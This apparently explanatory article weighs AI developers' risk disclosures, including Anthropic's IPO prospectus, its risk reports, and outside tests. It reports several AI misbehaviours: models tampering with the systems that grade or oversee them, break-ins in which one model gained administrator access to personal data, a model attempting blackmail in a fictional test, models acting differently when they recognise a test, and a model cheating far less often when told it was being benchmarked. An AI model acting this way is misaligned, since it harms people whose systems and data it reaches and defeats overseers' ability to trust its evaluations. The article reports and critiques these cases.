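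| Document | Total pages | Pages on risk | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft, September | 261 | 80 | 31% |
| Anthropic's filed prospectus, October | 335 | 93 | 28% |
| SpaceX's prospectus | More than 250 | 38 | At most 15% |

The counts for the two filed documents come from an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and those for the draft come from Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a relevant comparison because it listed in June and owns an AI developer. But it also sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so AI is a smaller part of its shareholders' risk. A long section can also be repetitive. Mowshowitz, who read all of Anthropic's filing, found much of it to be boilerplate.

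Anthropic wrote in the draft that its models may be able to tell when it is testing them, and called this "a significant limitation" on judging how safe they are. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

In its filed prospectus, Anthropic says that models, including its own, have tried to interfere with the systems that grade or oversee them, and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. Anthropic also describes break-ins by four of its models, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One model gained administrator access and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic blames a testing partner's configuration error for connecting the models to the internet, and says the affected parties were notified. The article doesn't give dates for the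 break-ins or the notices.

The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety, and neither the Associated Press nor CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives a figure when describing the filed version. Anthropic said in the draft that the return on its safety investments was unclear, but that it believed "the market will reward" safe AI. To check that belief, an investor would need to know how much the company spends on safety and whether customers pay more as a result.

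OpenAI's Kwon told the Australian parliamentary inquiry that the share of the company's computing used to improve alignment had risen to a "low double-digit percentage". This figure is vague, and we can't compare it with the 6% of research computing that Anthropic reported for a week in July, because the two companies measured different things.

### Candour or legal protection?

Byron Deeter, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, praised the draft for its "unique set of disclosures" in an interview quoted in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. He thought companies had historically been much slower to raise such problems. His firm's investment may bias him, but SpaceX's shorter list partly supports his view. The State of AI, a small news site, adds that warning about AI's dangers had done Anthropic little harm and even helped its brand, whereas the company is legally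 liable for what it says in a prospectus.

The same liability encourages a company to disclose every risk it can think of, so that after an accident it can show investors that it warned them. Jay Ritter, who studies stock-market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticises the prospectus for counting harm only where it could cost Anthropic money. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention workers losing skills. He wants the company to publish a second document about risks to everyone else. He isn't neutral, since he runs a register of harms from AI and recommends it as a starting point. But securities law does limit the prospectus in the way he describes. Delaware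 requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. He thinks these reports describe effort more than results.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, without saying who creates the danger. The warning that models might resort to something like blackmail is similarly vague. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic presents this as a concern about advanced future systems, but the company's system card for Claude Opus 4 had already described that model attempting blackmail in a fictional test in 2025. The blackmail attempt was not a real case, but an investor would want to know about it.

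Fear of lawsuits can also make companies' disclosures more specific. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed investors to pursue a claim that Facebook had presented the misuse of users' data as only a possibility when it had already happened. The ruling gives a company's lawyers a reason to admit to past incidents, as Anthropic did with the break-ins. Anthropic had already announced them in July, though, so investor law only added detail to what was public.

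The document's long list of possible disasters looks much like ordinary legal protection. The developer's admission that its own monitoring has gaps is more candid, since it could discourage customers as well as investors.

### Reports that no listing required

Some of Anthropic's most specific admissions appear in its August risk report, which is unrelated to its sale of shares. Under its voluntary safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to publishing risk reports with some details removed, and aims to have outsiders review them. The August report named models' awareness of tests as a limitation more than two months before the prospectus. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous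 skills.

Anthropic also used a risk report to disclose a serious mistake. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the recording of dangerous biological content in about 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic searched these chats and flagged 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from its own teams. It conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its suppliers. A rival or a government can use these details to look for the same mistake elsewhere.

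A company can stop publishing a voluntary report. Anthropic says on its voluntary commitments page that a separate document serves as its compliance framework for California's SB 53. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its published compliance framework, but Anthropic's promise of detailed risk reports is in its voluntary policy. Anthropic already weakened that policy in 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

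Across the industry, voluntary openness was declining even before the break-ins. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 questions about topics such as training data, computing, risks and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. Part of the fall comes from new entrants and from changes to the questions that made the test harder. But Meta, which was in both editions, dropped from 60 to 31, which is hard to attribute to the harder test alone.

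The index rewards companies for describing their practices. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a full point for explaining how it acquired training data, based on a passage that lists general types of source, including public web pages, paid contractors and consenting users. A developer could score well on questions like this and still take months to report a failure such as a break-in.

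### Facts that outsiders could use

Direct notices gave outsiders the most useful facts about the break-ins. OpenAI emailed Services Australia to say which system had a weakness, roughly what the agent had done and what OpenAI had found no sign of. Services Australia shut the portal within a week. Hugging Face's public statement was useful to more people, because users learned from it that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. Investors got the prospectus months later and could do little with it except buy, sell or offer a lower price.

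Outsiders can sometimes get better facts about weaknesses in a model already on sale by testing it themselves. Buyers of Anthropic's shares read a general warning that its models may conceal their behaviour. The system card for Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, was more precise. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's automated audits, Anthropic judged that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company didn't say how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much.

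Another LessWrong user, peralice (2026), had published a partial answer the day before in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

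The experiment took a couple of days, the comparison used a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Even so, a company using Fable 5.2 could act on them immediately by checking the model's ordinary work instead of trusting its test scores. But testers need access to a model, and OpenAI has never released the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. For a model like that, outsiders have to rely on the developer's records or on a victim who notices the intrusion.
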